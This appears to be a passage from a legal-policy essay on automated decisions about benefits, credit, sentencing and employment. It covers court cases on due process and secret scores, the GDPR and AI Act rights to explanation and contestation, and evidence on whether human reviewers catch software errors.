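The grid makes it easier to match safeguards to decisions. Fully automated decisions need more testing beforehand and easier appeals afterwards, while in hybrid decisions officials should explain any departure from the score. The hybrid row is very broad, though, since it covers both officials who think a case through and those who just click "accept". In the Uber case, one written procedure produced both automated and hybrid decisions, so an agency may not know in advance which row a case will fall into.

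### Whether individual justice needs a person

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) traces many calls for human judgement to the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A statistical model cannot, because it bases its predictions about a claimant on the records of people who resembled her. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) objects to predictive algorithms in court on similar grounds. Their authority rests on knowledge of populations, while the law has claimed to evaluate the individual carefully.

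One reply is that officials who judge each case on its merits reach very different results. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions by judges in the same American courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain so wide a gap. It's doubtful that an applicant assigned to the first judge receives individual justice, even though a person decides her case.

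Defenders of models add that a model can weigh many more circumstances than a written rule can. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model on New York bail decisions. They estimated that following it could have cut missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, even though only the judges had seen the defendants. People also generalise, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A judge who draws a conclusion from a witness's nervousness relies on what nervous witnesses have usually been like.

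These replies are strong where the law requires a forecast, as it does for bail in New York. They're weaker where an official must decide whether it is fair to hold something against a person, because no later event shows who was right. A model also can't take into account a circumstance that nobody recorded.

### A claimant in hospital

Suppose a woman will lose her disability benefit unless she returns a renewal form by 1 March. She goes into hospital with a burst appendix on 20 February, comes home on 12 March and posts the form the next day. The form has boxes for her income and address but none for the reason for a delay. The program records the form as late and ends the payments.

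If a benefit claimant misses a deadline because she is in hospital and the statute allows no exceptions, an official would have to end her payments just as a machine would. Many statutes do allow exceptions. In German social law, for example, an authority must restore a missed statutory deadline on application if the person was not at fault. The authority has no discretion in this decision, so a test like the one in section 35a would allow a machine to make it. The social code's test works better here, because a hospital stay is a good reason to give the case to an official. German authorities that automate decisions must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. But only the tax return has a set place for such facts, a section where the taxpayer can ask for an official, so a benefit claimant has to find her own way to tell the office.

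The agency could add a box for hospital stays. Britain's rules on Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, similarly list the circumstances in which the office must accept a late claim. These include illness, with medical evidence, and a failure of the official computer system, but not the death of a husband or wife. No list will cover every reason, so the practical way to meet the Italian court's demand for an answer to every case is to add a box marked "other" that sends the form to a person.

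So Binns is right about this claimant, at least if the software handles only fixed fields. Officials may still be inconsistent, since one may take her word and another may insist on a letter from the hospital. But she is better off with an official who might approve her claim than with software that is certain to refuse it, and the agency can reduce the inconsistency with guidance and a second review.

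### A model that reads the letter

A language model can read what an applicant writes in a form's "other" box. It could recognise that a burst appendix explains a late form, so the argument that automated systems miss circumstances nobody created a field for no longer holds. The model's sense of a good excuse comes from past text, much as an official's comes from past experience, so Binns's contrast between judgement and generalisation looks less sharp here than it did for a scoring system.

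Decisions can become inconsistent again, because the model may answer the same letter differently on different days or favour people who write well. An agency can test for both faults by running one letter through the model a hundred times and by submitting the same facts in clumsy and polished prose, which would be hard to do with its staff.

The legal obstacles are more serious. A frozen language model does not revise its own rules, so it passes that part of the French test until the vendor replaces it with a new version the agency has not approved. The Austrian notes would require fresh approval and testing each time. But the French Council also relied on criteria defined in advance, and an instruction to accept "good reasons" leaves the model to determine what counts as one. The explanation it writes may not describe how it reached the result. When an official extends policy by accepting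 an excuse that it does not mention, a superior can ask him to defend the decision, but when a model does so, the agency acquires an exception that nobody adopted.

Much of this matters less if the model may accept an excuse or pass the case to an official, but may not refuse one. Brennan and colleagues similarly propose automating discretion only in the person's favour. The woman with appendicitis would get her money back sooner than if she waited for an official, and a mistaken extension would cost the agency a few weeks of benefit. Neither a model that reads letters nor an official who only reads the file would help someone too ill to write. The agency would have to try to contact them before stopping the payments.

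## Notice, reasons and the chance to contest

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property. In practice, the agency must tell the hospital patient before it stops her benefit, give its reasons, let her answer, and have someone impartial decide. English and EU administrative law impose similar duties under other names.

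In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes a person. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. In that case the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because recipients had already seen the reasons and could reply in writing.

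In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that software was defeating these protections. Systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning. Those in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules applied at each step, so the agency could not properly explain a decision even when it sent a letter. At the hearing, an officer who believed computers seldom err was likely to accept the computer's decision.

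Programmers also changed the rules when they turned them into code. Colorado's software prompted caseworkers to ask whether homeless applicants were "beggars", although neither federal nor state policy called for the question. If an applicant was refused because of her answer, the refusal rested on a rule that no official had adopted, and she would not know whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

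Citron thought the *Mathews* balance would make matters worse, because judges apply it as if each case stood alone. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find a coding error that costs one claimant $2,400 a year. No judge would make the state pay for that. But if the same error affects 1,000 claimants, correcting it is worth $2.4 million a year to them. The correction costs nothing extra for each additional person, whereas every additional hearing takes up somebody's time. Citron therefore wanted courts to count all the cases a program will decide.

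She also proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems, train hearing officers to expect errors, and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Independent experts would write test cases for agencies to run before launching a system and after every policy change. Vendors would publish their source code, though this would help individual claimants least, because they would still need an expert to read it.

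### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Every year an assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, such as help with eating, and software converts the answers into a spending limit. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and then processed the other entries. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, its letters did not explain why.

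The record in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), decided by the US District Court for the District of Idaho, showed serious flaws in the tool itself. The state had started with the records of 3,512 participants, but so many contained errors or gaps that its statistical software could use only 733. The state's managers estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of participants too little money. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not done so. Staff had once reviewed budgets on request and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had abolished these reviews.

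Participants could still appeal, but they had to prove that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The manager who decided the appeal did not have to give reasons for a refusal. Participants could go on to a hearing, but the state barred them from using the assessor's scoring booklet there because a publisher owned the copyright. Nearly 39% of participants had no guardian, and the state hoped that someone would volunteer to help them.

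Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He ordered the state to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to write a standard for appeals, give reasons, let people use the relevant pages of the booklet, and find each participant a committed helper before it confirmed a cut. He did not forbid the state to set budgets by formula, and said he was not demanding perfection. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the settlement gave participants a written standard, copies of their scoring booklets and clearer letters.

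The case supports Citron's point about costs. The judge awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 in interim fees for four years' work. No participant could have paid that to correct one budget, but the lawyers sued on behalf of everyone in the programme, so the fees came to about $111 per person.

### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Between 2011 and 2015 Houston's public schools rated many teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compare the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. In some years the scores counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. SAS, a private company, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

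Nine teachers and their union sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described a system that nobody outside SAS could check. The district did not audit the scores, and the union's expert failed to reproduce them despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate a mistaken score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's result.

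In the Houston teachers' case, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. The Houston district objected that the teachers' claim would force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith answered that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then dismiss people based on SAS's scores.

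The judge let only the teachers' claim about procedure go to trial. He rejected the others, including the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational, and wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So a teacher might be entitled to check how her score was calculated, but not to a good measure of her teaching. The district settled before trial, in October 2017, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

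Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more tolerant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk of reoffending, and gave him six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company would not disclose how the program weighted his answers.

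The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check his answers to the program's questionnaire and the public records it drew on, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from relying on COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had found it more likely to rate minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

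A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful, but not in which direction the score is wrong. A defendant cannot show that his own score is mistaken by pointing to a general warning. The court's best argument is that the score did not decide the outcome, but the Houston district had said the same about its scores. Smith did not believe it, because the district's written targets showed otherwise. A sentencing judge has no written target, so a defendant has almost no way to prove how much the words "high risk" affected the judge.

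### Welfare checks in the Netherlands and South Africa

A person can contest a score only if she knows that it exists. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, did not notify the people it assessed. The legislation allowed officials to draw on 17 categories of data but did not require them to tell people that the system had produced a report about them. The government also kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt.

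In its 2020 judgment, the court in The Hague accepted that the state had a good reason to fight benefit fraud. But officials had used the model only in poorer neighbourhoods, and the judges could not tell how it worked, so they could not check whether it was sound or discriminatory. This secrecy was a main reason they found a breach of the right to private life. The state did not appeal.

The claimants, mainly civil society organisations, challenged the legislation itself and did not have to produce a victim who could show a report. If they had needed one, the secrecy would have protected the system from review. The ruling does not ban risk profiling altogether, because the judges left room for a new law with better safeguards. But it went further than *Loomis*, where the defendant bore the disadvantage of not knowing how the score worked, because the government lost in The Hague for refusing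 to disclose how its system worked.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with almost no income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that rules made in 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the computer's decision final. The system checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and it could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. By Gaffley's figures, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

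The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants went to court. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Roberts (2026) reports his finding about the system's design in the headline *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to increase the grant over time and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

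Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the campaigners' claims that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. These are a litigant's figures. A 99% failure rate on appeal would be unremarkable if the first decisions were almost always right, but if a third of the database results were wrong, the appeals, which were also online only, were not finding the mistakes.

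The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges doubted whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. The cost argument mainly concerns the higher payments and income limit, and gives little reason to stop someone from explaining that a deposit was a loan. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, wrote that about 8 million people receive the grant. Damons also wrote that the government's plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the judgment.

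### Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

American due process does not protect customers against a bank or a phone company. In Europe the GDPR may protect them, and scholars argued for years about whether it obliges companies to explain automated decisions.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the article itself, but the negotiators left it out. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and her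 colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system, which a company could give before making any decision.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she needs it to contest the decision. Article 15 also lets her ask for it at any time, including after a refusal. If the system is fixed, an account of how it works, together with her own data, will usually explain her result.

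The dispute reached the EU's highest court in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Yet the score the agency sent her showed very good credit. The agency claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough to comply.

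In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. It cannot just send a formula or list every step of the calculation, and the system's complexity does not excuse it from explaining. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

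The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to data whenever that would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This is better than the approach in *Loomis*, where nobody outside the company had to see the method. But it works only if the authority has staff who can understand a scoring model. It is also slow, as CK had held a final judgment for more than five years and her case still had to go back to Vienna.

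For decisions that Article 22 covers, the Court has settled most of the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. When a loan officer makes a real choice with the help of a score, the company can still argue that the right does not apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover part of that gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with a few exceptions, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated.

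A fixed rule that people wrote by hand will usually fall outside the AI Act, including Article 86. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A deployer that bought its model from a vendor may know little about it, and can explain only as much as the vendor's documentation allows.

### What an explanation of a loan refusal should contain

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000, and the bank's software refuses her. Many such letters read like this:

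> We have assessed your application using your personal and financial information and our automated scoring system. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria at this time.

She learns that a computer took part and that she lost. A twenty-page appendix with the scoring formula would not help her either. The following letter would:

> Our software refused your application. No employee has looked at it. The software used your income (€2,100 a month), your existing repayments (€450 a month), your time in your present job (14 months) and two missed payments on a phone contract, which a credit agency reported to us. You scored 540, and we lend to applicants who score at least 580. The missed payments lowered your score by 45 points, and without them we would have approved the loan. If the agency's record is wrong, or if there is anything else we should know, you can reply by 30 June.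 An employee who can change the decision will then look at your case.

If the phone company went on billing the applicant after she cancelled the contract, and she has the email to prove it, she can now dispute the record. If the record is right, she knows that a higher income is not her most pressing need. The letter does not disclose the formula, so the bank keeps most of it secret, although a competitor who collected thousands of such letters could learn something about the weights.

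This is a realistic demand. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and under the federal regulation it is not enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders often respond with short standard phrases such as "delinquent credit obligations". These are better than nothing, but the applicant cannot learn from them which debt the lender meant or whether it decided the matter.

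### The case for a right to contest, and its critics

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give people an individual right to challenge automated decisions, including those made by private companies. Most American proposals had focused on testing and auditing systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban support that too, but an audit does not correct the decision about a particular person, and letting people challenge decisions treats them as more than data points. They see the right as a continuation of the American due process tradition.

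They also point out that a right to contest can mean very different things, depending on whether the law fixes the procedure or leaves it to the company. Under American credit card law, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must investigate within two billing cycles and may not collect the disputed sum in the meantime. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision and normally requires the company to respond within a month. It does not specify whether the decision stands in the meantime or what evidence the company must consider, so a bank could look at the same score again and send the same answer.

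Critics of relying on individual rights object that few people use them, as Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued about explanations in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). In the United States, the health policy research organisation KFF found that patients appealed about 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals of prior authorisation in 2023, and that the insurers reversed about 82% of those appealed. Not all of the refusals were automated, but they show what happens when correction depends on complaints. Of every 100 refusals, patients appealed about 12 and insurers reversed about 10. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 88 refusals were probably wrong less often. But if even one in eight of them was wrong, more mistakes went uncorrected than were corrected.

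This is a good reason not to rely on contestation alone. The right is still useful to the ten who won, and their success may alert a regulator to the others.

Another objection is that the explanation may be false. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, distinguishes simple models, such as a decision tree whose steps anyone can follow, from complex ones that engineers can explain only afterwards, using methods such as LIME and Shapley values. These methods estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the result, and Douglas argues that their approximations become less reliable as the model becomes more complex. A wrong explanation could lead someone to correct the wrong thing, or persuade her that an unfair decision was fair. He would therefore allow full automation only with models that people can interpret, and never to predict what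 a person will choose to do, including whether she will default on a loan.

If the bank's model is complex, his worry is justified for the statement that missed payments "cost you 45 points", because that number is an estimate. His worry is much weaker for the statement that the bank would otherwise have approved the loan, because the bank can test this by deleting the missed payments and running the same model again with everything else unchanged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the EU Court's suggestion about different data is similar. To run this test, the bank needs to keep the version of the model it used, which is another argument for Citron's audit trails.

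A true statement of this kind can still mislead. The woman might also have got the loan with €300 more income a month, or by asking for €5,000, and the bank chooses which of these to mention. If her postcode had made the difference, the bank would have an incentive to mention her income instead. She could not discover the postcode's effect herself, but an authority with access to the model could, by changing one item at a time in a few thousand applications.

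The law could also make one person's successful challenge help others affected by the same error. In Australia, tribunal rulings against individual Robodebt debts did not stop the department from averaging other people's income. An organisation that finds a faulty rule or bad data source while reviewing a complaint can search its records for everyone else affected. If the law required that search, people who never appealed would get their money back too.

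## Whether a human reviewer makes an automated decision acceptable

A right to contest a decision helps only the people who use it, so lawmakers also try to catch mistakes earlier by requiring a person to oversee the software or check its result before it takes effect. This requirement is their most common response to doubts about automated decisions, but it prevents mistakes only if that person notices when the software is wrong.

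### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as most AI that assesses benefit claims. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The people whom the deployer puts in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
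- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it in any particular case;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects, the EU AI Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate, although police and border forces are the most likely users. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendments postponing these duties did not change their content.

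Article 14 is mainly about what reviewers are able to do. A provider could perhaps meet its provision on over-reliance with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that over-reliance also depends on a system's design and the setting where people use it, which the act's focus on providers does not adequately address. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is no clear standard yet for when oversight counts as "effective".

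The UK has no equivalent act, so its requirements come mostly from data protection law. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, advises that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. It also cites a 2025 Austrian ruling on the public employment service's software for assessing jobseekers. In judging whether the decisions were solely automated, the court gave weight to the fact that the service trained its advisers to assess cases independently, routinely scrutinised results, kept records, discussed outcomes with jobseekers and offered an independent review. An individual adviser could not arrange most of these measures without the organisation.

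### What reviewers do in practice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in cockpit crews. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996 as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a simulated flying task, Skitka and colleagues later found that people with a reliable but imperfect aid performed worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. A benefits officer makes the same kinds of mistake if she overlooks a payslip that the software left out or confirms a fraud flag that the payslips in the file disprove.

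Recent experiments suggest that people vary a good deal in how often they follow incorrect automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who made judgements with the help of AI advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion, or resisting advice they should have taken, at 45.1% and 44.4%. An agency that worries only about reviewers obeying the computer may therefore overlook those who reject good results. But the participants were not working through a queue of files under a manager's supervision, so we can infer little from the 9% figure about the rate in a benefits office.

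The effort needed to correct a system seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. Offices often create this extra work by letting an officer accept a result with one click but requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

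Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects much of the evidence on human review in real institutions. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the London police's trials of live facial recognition. Of the computer's 42 matches, officers considered 26 credible, but the researchers could confirm only eight as correct.

American judges have shown the opposite tendency. In several jurisdictions they often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may have good reason to depart from a score, because it can leave out things she has to consider, such as a threat to a particular victim, but a racial pattern is harder to explain innocently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes laboratory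 work in which Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without a risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a score predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding some of them required a supervisor's approval. The screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could look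 up the family's records, whereas the London officers had little more than an image and a stranger in a crowd. Reviewers probably do better when they have other information to check the software's result against.

### A thousand flagged claims

Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, but 300 of them are legitimate. An officer reviews each claim before the agency stops payment. If she corrects 20% of the errors and never clears anyone who committed fraud, 60 people keep their money and 240 lose it wrongly.

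| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions left | Share of confirmed flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 30% |
| Corrects 20% | 60 | 240 | 26% |
| Corrects 80% | 240 | 60 | 8% |

An official has now signed all 240 wrong decisions. If she has the authority to overturn the flag and does look at the file, her review may well satisfy the test of meaningful human involvement, even though she misses four errors in five. In the UK, the claimants would then lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22C. If more than 60 of the 300 would have contested successfully, her review has made the group worse off, unless ordinary benefit appeals make up the difference.

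If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong flags, their signature is much better evidence that a flag is correct. Only about one in 13 confirmed flags is wrong, so an appeal body has some reason to trust them. The 60 people whose wrong flags are still confirmed need a way to appeal, but they no longer depend on a review that misses most errors.

How often a reviewer disagrees with the software does not show whether she is catching its errors. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the software is really deciding, which is sensible. But an officer who overturned every fifth of 1,000 flags without reading the files would, on average, clear 60 innocent people and 140 guilty ones, leaving 380 mistakes where the software alone made 300. Her override rate would be 20%, close to the 24% of a careful officer who corrects 80% of the software's errors.

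A reviewer's value also depends on how bad the software is. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount in *Humans in the Loop* how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The agency sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people did not check, and began taking tax refunds and wages from those who did not reply. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings and, in settling a class action, promised to involve a person in every future finding.

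The two groups of cases may have differed, so the reviewers may not account for the whole improvement. If both groups started with 930 false accusations in every 1,000, the reviewers would have had to clear 875 of the 930 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, leaving 55 false findings among 125. They would have caught 94% of the errors, yet nearly half of the people still accused would have been innocent. The agency should have switched off software this poor instead of adding reviewers.

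### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green reaches the same conclusion about oversight policies in general. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He finds that all three approaches rely on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide.

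Like Palmiotto, Green objects that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the most controversial systems. When people have discretion, they tend to override algorithms at the wrong moments. Policies on "meaningful" human input require reviewers who can override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers in courts and welfare offices can generally override the system, but the results are no better. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked were less able to detect its errors.

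Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a structural problem with human oversight. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. Green finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, where Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence on the ground that the risk score had not changed it. The score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and when it does, an assurance that the judge remained in charge is not enough of a safeguard.

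His other criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can advertise the software's precision when buying it, then point to the human reviewer when somebody complains. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". Oversight rules can also shift the blame onto the reviewer.

Green would keep human reviewers but require the agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, including evidence that the proposed human oversight works. An elected body or the public would then have to approve. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. He would ban some uses altogether, such as facial recognition by the police. Where a decision calls for a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he thinks a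 person should decide without it.

Green is right to make the agency prove that human review works, since the agency can run tests and a claimant cannot. Democratic approval is a less dependable safeguard than he suggests, because it depends on what the approving body is told. Australia's Cabinet approved the proposal that led to Robodebt after receiving misleading advice about its legality. Bainbridge's irony, that people are left to monitor a system installed because it outperforms them, has less force where the reviewer can find out something new. A program may predict fraud better than an officer can from the same file, but the officer can telephone the claimant.

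### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof and colleagues also think legislators add people to automated decisions carelessly, though they take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators assume that adding a person will combine human flexibility with machine consistency, but it can just as easily combine the machine's rigidity with the person's bias. It also creates tasks that people do badly, such as staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong.

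They distinguish nine jobs that a legislator might want the person to do. In a benefits office these would look roughly as follows.

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the claimant's circumstances |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person and not as a data record |
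| Accountability | Answers for the decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that the agency has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slows decisions down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software would otherwise replace |
| Interface | Enters the claimant's answers and passes on the result |

A human reviewer needs different powers for different jobs. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To give reasons, she must understand how the agency reached the result, but need not be able to change it. To slow the process down, she only needs to take longer than the computer. Crootof and colleagues recommend that a law requiring human involvement should state which job the human is meant to do, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the requirement has worked. They read the oversight duty in the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a mixture of error correction and respect for dignity.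 The final Article 14 aims to reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", which leaves much the same mixture.

Green's evidence is mostly about how well reviewers correct errors. An officer who catches only one error in five may still explain a decision well and listen to the claimant properly. That can be a good reason to employ her, but it doesn't justify the agency telling the public that she protects them from the software's mistakes.

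### Better arrangements

Defenders of human review can reply that these studies mostly show what happens when organisations do it badly, for example by giving reviewers too little time. An officer who spends half an hour on each of 1,000 files needs 500 hours, or about 13 weeks. At two minutes each, she finishes within a week. An agency that bought the software to save staff time will prefer two minutes, and at that speed she can do little except confirm the software's result.

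Several changes to how reviewers work look promising. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to form a preliminary view before seeing its recommendation. An agency can also make it as easy to reject a result as to accept it. If a language model summarises the file, the officer should also have the original documents, because she cannot notice an omission from the summary alone.

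Automation bias has persisted in studies even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Warnings may not do much either. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that found limited effects from the kind of warning *Loomis* requires. The cadets at West Point did better than the public, but they may have already differed from the public before they arrived.

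An officer's incentives may make human review ineffective. In many American states, doctors must consult a database before prescribing opioids, and its software gives patients a risk score. The vendor insists that the doctor decides. Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who prescribes despite a high score risks prosecution, which discourages doctors from correcting the software's mistakes. A benefits officer who has to account for every fraudster she let through, but not for innocent people she penalised, also has a reason to go along with the software when it flags someone.

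A second reviewer, which Article 14 already requires for some face matches, is most useful when the reviewers are good. If two officers each independently catch 20% of the 300 errors, 192 remain, compared with 12 if each catches 80%. The second officer will catch fewer than this if she can see the first one's answer, or if both rely on the same misleading summary.

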